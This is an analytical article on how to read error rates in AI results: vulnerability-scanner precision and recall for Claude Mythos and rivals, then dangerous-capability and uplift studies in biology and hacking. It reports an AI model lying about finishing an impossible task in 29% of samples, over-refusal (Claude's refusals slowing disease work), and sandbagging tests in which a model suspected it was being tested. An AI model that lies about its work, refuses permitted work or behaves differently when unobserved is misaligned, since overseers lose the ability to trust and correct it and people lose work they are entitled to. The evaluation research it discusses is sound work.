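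On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. It considered the model too dangerous to release, but gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. Ten days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the site Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had shown only its successes. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, but Schneier and Lie misreported this as agreement in all 198.

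### From 23,019 candidates to 1,094

Fuller counts came on May 22, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They cover more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

| Stage | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Mythos reported | 23,019 | |
| Candidates that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of the 23,019 |
| Of those, candidates that people assessed | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
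| Assessed candidates that proved valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of the 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of the 1,752 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing. They reproduced each problem and rated its severity again. They rejected 165 candidates and downgraded another 493. The model was therefore wrong in 9.4% of the assessed cases about having found a vulnerability, and in 37.6% about having found a serious one.

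The same announcement opens with a different number, more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities. Most or all of these are flaws that the Glasswing partners found in their own software, and Anthropic did not say what share of the total had proved valid. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but neither company published the rate. Mozilla's figure is firmer because it counts 271 vulnerabilities that the developers of the Firefox browser found with Mythos and then fixed.

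### A "true-positive rate" that is precision

Anthropic calls the 90.6% a true-positive rate. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) defines this as the share of human-reviewed findings that were confirmed as valid, which is precision. In statistics and medicine, "true positive rate" means recall, so a reader who knows the standard term would conclude that Mythos finds nine out of ten vulnerabilities in the code it reads.

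The counts don't show what share of the vulnerabilities Mythos found, because nobody knows how many the code contains. Finding 3,900 serious flaws in these projects would mean a recall of 78% if they contained 5,000, but about 8% if they contained 50,000. Precision could be 62.4% in both cases.

### Are there 3,900 serious flaws?

The figure of 3,900 is Anthropic's extrapolation. The company wrote that Mythos was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities even if it found nothing more, and multiplying 6,202 by 62.4% gives about 3,870.

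Anthropic did not explain how the firms picked their 1,752 cases. If they picked at random, this would be a good estimate, with a 95% interval of about 3,750 to 4,000. If they started with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the other 4,450 would be confirmed. At half the confirmation rate for those, the total would be about 2,500. The estimate could also be too low, since some of the 16,817 candidates that Mythos rated medium or low may be serious.

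Later figures support the extrapolated share of valid findings better than the severity ratings. The valid share held up as the firms reviewed more findings, and by November it was 94.2% of 6,376 findings of all severities. In April the contractors had agreed with 89% of the severity ratings, but in May the firms kept only 69% of the valid reports in the high or critical range. These two percentages measure different things, but the first 198 reports were probably an unusually good sample.

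The software's maintainers are stricter still. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers therefore confirmed at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. If the same held for all 6,202 candidates, and about 9% of those were invalid, maintainers would rate at most about 3,150 as high or critical. This figure is rough because the findings with two ratings, like the 1,752, are not a random sample.

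### What the dashboard and its critics count

As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, acknowledged 3,635 of them, and patched 629 of the flaws.

The dashboard describes the 5,087 reports as vulnerabilities that Anthropic has disclosed. But 3,225 of them (63%) went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and a label on the dashboard notes that these may contain false positives. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It reports over 29,000 "candidate vulnerabilities", of which people had reviewed about 6,000, but the next sentence calls the reviewed candidates "6,000 vulnerabilities". The error is small because over 90% of reviewed candidates prove valid,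 but it would matter much more if all 29,000 candidates were called vulnerabilities.

Critics' figures also depend on the choice of denominator. In September, Garrity reported that only 202 findings, or 0.8%, had been fixed. That percentage is based on all 26,153 candidates, including those that maintainers had not been told about and so could not fix. Maintainers had fixed about 9%, still a low share, of the roughly 2,300 findings in the ledger that they had received and Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

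Garrity also doubted the true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This comparison can't test that rate, because Anthropic can withdraw a report in a day, while a repair may take months. The 245 were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 findings. Even if every withdrawal was a false alarm, the other 91%, most of which had no outcome yet, could still turn out to be valid.

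By November the ledger held 7,349 findings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 217 had been fixed, 419 had been withdrawn and about 1,654 were duplicates of flaws already reported. VulnCheck found it odd that the true-positive rate had still risen to 94.2%. This is partly because Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, along with real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. That definition makes sense for judging whether a model recognises flaws, but duplicates should be excluded when counting how many new flaws it found. VulnCheck put duplicates at 4.4% of all findings, which understates its own case because most of those findings are candidates that have never reached the ledger. Duplicates make up 23% of those that have.

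Even the number of repairs depends on the list. The ledger has 217 and the dashboard has 629. VulnCheck separately counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities. A headline saying that seven months of work produced 217 fixes would match the ledger, but 217 is probably not the actual total.

### One batch of reports, 91% valid and 11% valid

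How "valid" is defined can change the result more than the choice of any of these denominators. The clearest example comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. On November 5, its maintainers received an automated email from Anthropic's free scanning service reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), who leads the maintainers, describes their assessment in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

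| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's published rate. But the email had promised vulnerabilities, and only 11% of the reports identified one. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many problems as vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity level, so more of the reports would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a few months earlier.

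The model had rated 44 of the reports in this batch low and one medium, so the batch doesn't test the 62.4% figure. It is more relevant to the 16,817 candidates from May that Mythos rated below high. About 15,300 of those would be real at a rate of 91%, and about 1,900 would be vulnerabilities at a rate of 11%. One well-maintained project can't show which rate is closer to the truth for a thousand others, but calling all 23,019 candidates "vulnerabilities" assumes a rate even higher than 91%.

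An earlier scan of curl had a similar result. In May, a report made with Mythos listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours, Stenberg and his colleagues judged that only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Three were false positives that described behaviour already in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The word "confirmed" amused Stenberg because only the AI had confirmed the findings. He called the excitement about Mythos mostly marketing, but he also wrote that AI tools in general find flaws far better than older code analysers.

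One out of five is weak evidence about precision, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 62%. The same report described about twenty bugs that it did not claim were vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

### What the scans missed

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that some security experts attributed the result more to curl's robust code than to any weakness in Mythos. A heavily checked program has few flaws left to find, and this low base rate also raises the share of a scanner's reports that are false.

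Later events weaken this defence. The next release of curl, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record according to Stenberg, and by mid-November he had counted 81 confirmed in 2026. The one found by the May scan was due to appear in the June release. Most of the other 17 were probably already in the code that Mythos had read. If all of them were, the scan's recall was at most 1 in 18. One person ran this scan once, and repeated scans with better instructions might have found more. Even so, recall can be far below a "true-positive rate" of 90%.

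A scan that finds nothing can also mislead, because flaws may remain. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's scanner listed none. Within days AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, sent 29 reports, six of which became entries in the CVE catalogue. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, describes these findings. It is not clear from the title that "zero" refers only to further flaws, since earlier scans had already found some. AISLE did not find everything either. By Stenberg's count, the October 14 release was due to fix another 22 vulnerabilities.

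AISLE's autonomous AI system found the six curl flaws, but a machine-written summary in SnipVote's *Six curl CVEs after OpenAI and Anthropic came back with zero* (2026) credited them to "human researchers" and concluded that experienced humans catch what models miss.

### Eight out of eight

In April, AISLE had made a contrasting claim that cheap models could do much of what Mythos did. Anthropic's showcase example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A function copied data from the network into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the data's length, so an attacker could overwrite the memory beyond that block. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models just this function, with an explanation of where its data came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens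 (the word fragments that models read and write).

The test contained only flawed code, so it measured only recall. A second showcase flaw, in OpenBSD, was much harder, and only one of the eight models worked out the whole mechanism.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded on April 9 with a fuller test of six models, three runs each, on both versions:

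| Model | Flawed code flagged | Repaired code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Recall was 100% and the false positive rate was 67%. Most of the false alarms were based on the idea that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, but that type of variable cannot hold negative values.

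Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is flawed. A scanner with these error rates would flag the flawed function and about 6,666 sound ones. A flagged function would have a 1 in 6,667 chance of being flawed, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan, so the flag would be of little use.

Ordinary code would probably produce far fewer false alarms. The repaired function is an unusually hard negative, since it still copies network data into a fixed space and differs from the flawed version only by one check. Most functions in an operating system do nothing so suspicious. Tuzhykov's message filter likewise made its mistakes on near-copies of harmful messages. The 18 runs also concern a single function, so they are closer to one observation than to 18. But even a much lower rate leaves a lot of checking:

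| False positive rate | False alarms among 9,999 sound functions | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 6,666 | 0.015% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |

GPT-OSS-120b's clean record doesn't settle the matter. With three runs and no false alarm, a true rate as high as 63% is still possible.

The investor Tunguz wrote in *The jagged frontier of AI security* that cheaper models had produced fewer false positives than leading models. That claim came from another part of Fort's article, in which over 25 models judged one short piece of harmless code that looks dangerous. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 passed that test but flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time. GPT-OSS-120b did the reverse. One snippet can't establish a false positive rate for any model.

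### AISLE's reply

Fort accepted that models that raise so many false alarms would overwhelm maintainers, and argued that this is why the system around the model matters more than the model. Fort's second article, *System Over Model*, tested a simple system. One step describes what a file does, a second looks for flaws, and a third challenges each finding over several rounds and discards those that fail. Six models, three of them from the earlier test, each read the whole 1,653-line file three times with the flaw and three times with it repaired. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed file and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file.

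For the three models in both tests, false alarms fell from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9, and hits fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. Fewer false alarms usually come with more missed flaws, and the trade was a good one here. But Fort scored only whether a run reported this particular flaw, so other false alarms in the same file did not count. The false alarm rate of 1 in 18 therefore understates how many false alarms a user would see.

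The system's full scan of FreeBSD gives some idea of that noise. It covered about 35,000 files, and hundreds of findings survived the final step. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that the system was most confident about and reported several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Fort did not say what share of the 30 to 40 were real. The whole project cost under $100 in model fees, so such a scan may be worthwhile even with poor precision if reviewing the top of the list is enough.

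In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar independently reran AISLE's system on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B, a model that fits on a home computer's graphics card. The system marked 30 findings as valid. After checking all of them against the code, clearbluejar judged only one to be a real defect, a precision of about 3%. That defect was not the famous flaw.

The miss turned out to be bad luck. Gemma found the famous flaw in all 17 further runs on the same file, so a single run had given a recall of zero for a model that succeeded in 17 of 18. The false alarms were harder to eliminate. An additional step, which checked whether an attacker could reach the code, cut the 30 findings to 5, but those still needed checking by hand. When clearbluejar gave this step the famous flaw, it kept the flaw in all five attempts.

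### Semgrep's test and who sells what

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, objected that AISLE had isolated the relevant code before asking the models to find the flaws. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each showcase flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability, running each model eight times per flaw. On the OpenBSD flaw, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 1 of 40 runs. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 did so in 2 of its 8 runs, and the other four models never did.

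When the researchers supplied only the relevant function, the three leading models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs. Semgrep still concluded that no model had found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That is true only under Semgrep's strictest score, which also required particular details of the overflow. The scoring also produced a false positive on the OpenBSD flaw, giving full marks to a DeepSeek answer that mentioned all the right elements and then declared the code safe.

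Fort had already conceded much of Semgrep's point when he called his results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan. The two companies' whole-file results also differ less than they seem to. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs inside AISLE's system, which includes worked examples of such bugs, and in a quarter of the runs with Semgrep's plain request. Semgrep tested no repaired code, so its study has no false positive rate, even though Semgrep lists an acceptable false positive rate first among the things that matter in a scanner.

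All of them have something to sell. Anthropic offers Claude Security, a code-scanning product, and AISLE sells a competing system that works with any company's models. Semgrep concluded that models do better when conventional software first narrows the search, a result it called "not unwelcome", and clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building such systems. Fort made the strongest claim, writing in a forum comment that it was very clear that Mythos is not significantly better than much cheaper models. Part of the evidence was a university's count of discovered flaws, but AISLE outranked Anthropic in only four of its eight categories. The count also omits how much code each company searched and how many false reports it sent.

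## Does a failed or passed danger test show that a model is safe or dangerous?

When an AI model reports a flaw in a program, somebody can check it by reading the code. It is much harder to check whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus or break into a company's network. AI companies therefore run dangerous-capability tests, in which a model, or a person working with it, attempts tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The results influence which safeguards a company adds and whether it releases the model.

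Such a test can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, and nobody knows how often either happens.

### Misses and false alarms

A test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers give the model poor instructions, too few attempts or too little computing power. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking skills in 2026, it allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on long ones. OpenAI reported that performance was still improving at those limits, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than the test suggests. Refusals also lower scores, but someone who gets around them would have access to the model's full ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that GPT-5.5 refused so much of one biology test that the results were hard to interpret.

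Models may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The research group Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on one test, and it scored 99.6%. This is reassuring, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed that it suspected a test of its alignment, so it might behave differently in a test it did not recognise.

A low score may sometimes result from how the test is scored rather than from a lack of ability. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 sets of five proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but didn't tell it how many would bind. The model found the answer within four attempts for only 0.4% of the sets, and OpenAI concluded that its ability was minimal. But picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time on a single attempt. A score so far below chance suggests that the model usually named several proteins or none, or that something in the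 examples misled it. It may still have been able to tell which protein was most likely to bind.

Leaked questions can cause false alarms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few participants found questions from two public tests in full on the internet. A model could have read the same pages in training. To avoid this, one test in OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 system card uses 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet published (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). But 21 results can measure an ability only roughly.

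False alarms also arise because most test tasks are unlike real work, and this problem is harder to fix. For example, carrying out an experiment takes more than knowing why it failed.

### Why the error rates are unknown

Engineers need conversations that people have already identified as dangerous to measure a misuse filter's recall. Similarly, they would need models already known to be dangerous to measure a danger test's recall, and models known to be harmless to measure its false positive rate. No such set of labeled models exists. Nobody can ethically let would-be attackers try out each model, and a year without a biological attack proves little because such attacks are very rare anyway. There are also few leading models, and many of them are closely related. Whether a model is dangerous also depends on who uses it and with what tools, so a model that is harmless when a novice uses it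 could be dangerous when an expert does.

The pass marks are also unreliable. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile score among 12 PhD experts, which was 36.4%. That is close to the third-best expert's score, so a different dozen experts could easily have produced a different mark.

Biology tests used to be most informative when models failed them. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, explains that companies could help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts, since a model that can't answer an expert's questions is unlikely to replace the expert. But models now beat experts on most of these tests, and passing is much weaker evidence of danger than failing was of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, and all of them score between 48.3% and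 61%, against a human reference of 31%. If that reference is the alarm threshold, the test flags every model, so its recall may be perfect but it can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

Researchers have therefore turned to studies of uplift, which measure how much better people do with an AI system than without it.

### "No significant difference" in 2024

Two studies from January 2024 shaped the early debate. One was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students tasks related to creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned some people in each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. It found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive.

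RAND (2024), a research institute, had teams of researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had the internet and a chatbot from summer 2023, others had only the internet, and experts scored their plans. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that there were 15 teams of three people and that eight of the teams had a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in scores. This means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. It does not mean there is a 64% probability that chatbots make no difference.

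By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Power is in effect the study's recall, and it is low in small studies. Even if RAND had split its 15 teams as evenly as possible, it would have had 80% power only for improvements of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, enough to lift an average plan into the top 7% of plans made without a chatbot. OpenAI's study was larger, but if it split its 50 biologists evenly, it had 80% power among its biologists only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, enough to lift an average result into the top fifth or so.

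OpenAI's wording reflected this uncertainty, but RAND's publicity did not. DailyAI quotes the title "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack", and Walsh quotes the claim that language models "do not increase the risk". RAND's study had detected no difference between written plans, but it could have detected only a very large one.

In December 2025 RAND published an essay with nearly the opposite title, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. In it, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that weapons work depends less on hands-on experience than many assessments assume. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry for an explosive. Both titles could be true, since they concern models more than two years apart, but the essay relies on case studies and doesn't overturn the earlier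 experiment.

### Where "94% of expert virologists" came from

By 2025 the discussion was mostly about a different result, that OpenAI's o3 had "outperformed 94% of expert virologists" on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment had failed, often with a photograph. After review, 322 questions remained. The test leaves out the most hazardous material.

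Zhang and colleagues explain that, for each question, a model or expert had to pick out all the correct statements from a list of 4 to 10. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They answered only questions in their declared areas of expertise and averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio got the 94% figure by comparing o3 with each virologist on the questions matched to that person.

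The 94% is the share of virologists whom o3 outscored, and o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. The published percentages for six models, from 53% to 94%, would all fit a panel of 36 virologists. If so, o3 beat 34 of them, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 82% to 98%. The answer key is also a consensus of several virologists. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed the views of the whole field, whereas each expert worked alone. In a real laboratory, an expert would ask a colleague.

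SecureBio says that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. METR repeats the number accurately, as a result on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. News reports described the questionnaire as laboratory work, though no model or virologist did any for this test. In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow wrote in TIME that the models outperformed virologists "in problem-solving in wet labs", and eWeek wrote of "specialized laboratory tasks".

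### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 tested o3 and other leading models in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the safety filters off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

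Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, which would have given them about a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% power). Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

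Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But the researchers tested several tasks in two groups of participants, which makes it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. In that model, AI multiplies success at a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

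A reporter could therefore cite the same trial to claim that AI made novices 21% less likely to succeed, made them 42% more likely to succeed, or made no significant difference. The most useful summary is probably that AI models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists, but the trial can't rule out that they doubled a low success rate.

It is also weak evidence about newer models, because bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They went through the AI group's chats and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which seemed to show that manual skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested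 wrong pieces of DNA, and then used those. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the manual step could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with good advice.

AI already had a large effect on computer-based tasks in 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). For six of the eight sets, the data came from ten people who alternated between working with and without AI. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so someone who copied the models' answers would have shown a large uplift. Participants in the laboratory could not succeed by copying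 answers, because they had to keep cells alive.

Smaller laboratory trials can provide even less evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2025 pilot with five people in each group. Even if four of the five people with AI had succeeded and only one of the five without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

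### From a better score to an attack

The figure "4.16 times as accurate" compares test scores. It does not mean four times the danger, because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, can get the materials and completes every step without being caught. The ratio also depends on a low starting score. If the comparison group had answered a quarter of the questions correctly, even a perfect score would be only four times as accurate.

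In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records how AI's uplift in the laboratory relates to the risk of an outbreak. The median forecast was a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The researchers then asked them to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the forecast risk.

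This makes sense if novices account for only part of the danger. Suppose a third of the risk comes from novices who would use AI, and the rest comes from accidents and trained people whom AI doesn't help. If AI made the novices five times as likely to succeed, the total risk would be about 2.3 times as high.

These forecasts are judgments, and the forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of their original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. They had also expected AI to help more than the trial found. Their median predictions were 27% success with AI and 12% without it. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

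AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) concluded directly from the virology test that public models "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". It argued that a few hundred people from top virology programmes have the skills to make a biological weapon, and that chatbots could give those skills to hundreds of millions. This equates access to a model that does well on the test questions with a virologist's training. The laboratory trial later found no sign that novices using such models came close to that level of skill.

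### One attempt, five attempts or sixteen

In hacking tests, a model often works alone and can try the same task many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated jailbreaks.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 12 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
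| 1% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 83% | 99% | 99.7% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten can therefore appear to have a 72% success rate. The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 uses several values of k. The UK AI Security Institute's results include both one attempt and five:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks, one attempt | 66.7% ± 15.9% | 52.4% ± 19.2% |
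| The same tasks, five attempts | 90.5% ± 12.9% | 71.4% ± 19.8% |
| 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 of 10 attempts | no success |

The card does not give the number of expert-level tasks, but the percentages and margins for five attempts fit a set of 21 tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving 19 and GPT-5.4 solving 15. Adding the margin of error to GPT-5.5's 90.5% gives 103.4%, which is impossible, while the Wilson interval is 71% to 97%. The institute said GPT-5.5's lead was within the margin of error.

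If GPT-5.5 had the same 66.7% chance of solving every task, it would solve 99.6% of them within five attempts. It actually solved 90.5%, which suggests that it solves some tasks easily and others almost never. If so, more attempts would help less than the equal-chance calculation predicts.

For a model that succeeded once in ten attempts at the network exercise, the confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2% to 40%. The best result of any model was three in ten, which is not statistically significantly better than one in ten. GPT-5.4 never succeeded, but this is also weak evidence that it can't do the exercise, since a model with a true 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time.

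OpenAI's own network exercises use a looser rule. The model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, or 93%, but it could have done so with only 14 successes in 240 attempts, or 6%. For another set of challenges, the security company Irregular published both the share solved and the average success rate. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11, or 64%, with an average success rate of 26%.

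For the hacking contests in the card, OpenAI ran 16 attempts and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the best 12 of the 16, the figure is pass@16, because the best 12 include a success whenever any of the 16 attempts succeeded.

The right k for pass@k depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Someone looking for a way to exploit a program can run it at home, try hundreds of times and see when an attack works, so a large k is appropriate. Someone breaking into a well-guarded network may alert the defenders with the first mistake, so the single-attempt rate, pass@1, is more relevant. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using pass@1 in its test on web applications. In biology, each attempt can take weeks, so k is small.

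The single-attempt rate also matters for a criminal who attacks many networks once each, because multiplying it by the number of targets gives the expected number of successes. At 10%, attacks on 1,000 networks like the one in the exercise would succeed about 100 times, though the interval runs from about 20 to 400. Real networks may well be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defences and the exercise assumed that the attacker was already inside.

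### Acting on a possible false alarm

A company that sees a positive result has to decide without knowing how likely it is to be correct. Suppose p is the probability that the model is dangerous, M is the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and F is the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the case when

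p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, restricting a model is worthwhile once p, the probability that it is dangerous, exceeds about 1%. A test can therefore justify safeguards even if most of the models it flags are safe. Forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with a rise in the annual risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak cost $1 trillion, that rise would add $4 billion to the expected loss in a single year.

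Time is another argument for acting early. AI Frontiers points out that building safeguards can take months and that waiting for proof of a threat means acting too late. METR agrees that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in both biology and hacking and switched on the corresponding safeguards without waiting for such proof.

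One argument against restriction is that, in the same formula, a large enough M makes any probability above zero justify any restriction, so the test result no longer matters. When every new model exceeds the experts' score, restricting whatever the test flags means restricting every new model. The harm from false alarms is also certain and recurring, while the benefit of restriction depends on a probability for which experts' estimates span a 200-fold range. Claude's refusals during the hantavirus outbreak show that this harm can include slower work against disease. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told TIME that AI could speed up vaccine development and help scientists in countries that lack such expertise.

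Much of this disagreement is about F, which companies can reduce. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the virology test, wants companies to give vetted researchers full access and withhold dangerous details from people who have just opened an account. OpenAI does something similar for security professionals. With a system like this, a false alarm means that a legitimate researcher has to apply for access, rather than losing the use of the model, although people with no institutional affiliation may find it harder to qualify.

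It also matters whether the company can correct its mistake. METR argues that a company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. A missed danger then does more harm, so the same uncertain test result is a stronger reason to hold the model back.

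## If a model lied in 29% of test runs, how often does it lie in use?

Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples about having finished an impossible programming task. To estimate how often the model will lie about ordinary work, a programmer would also need other numbers, starting with the share of tasks that are impossible.

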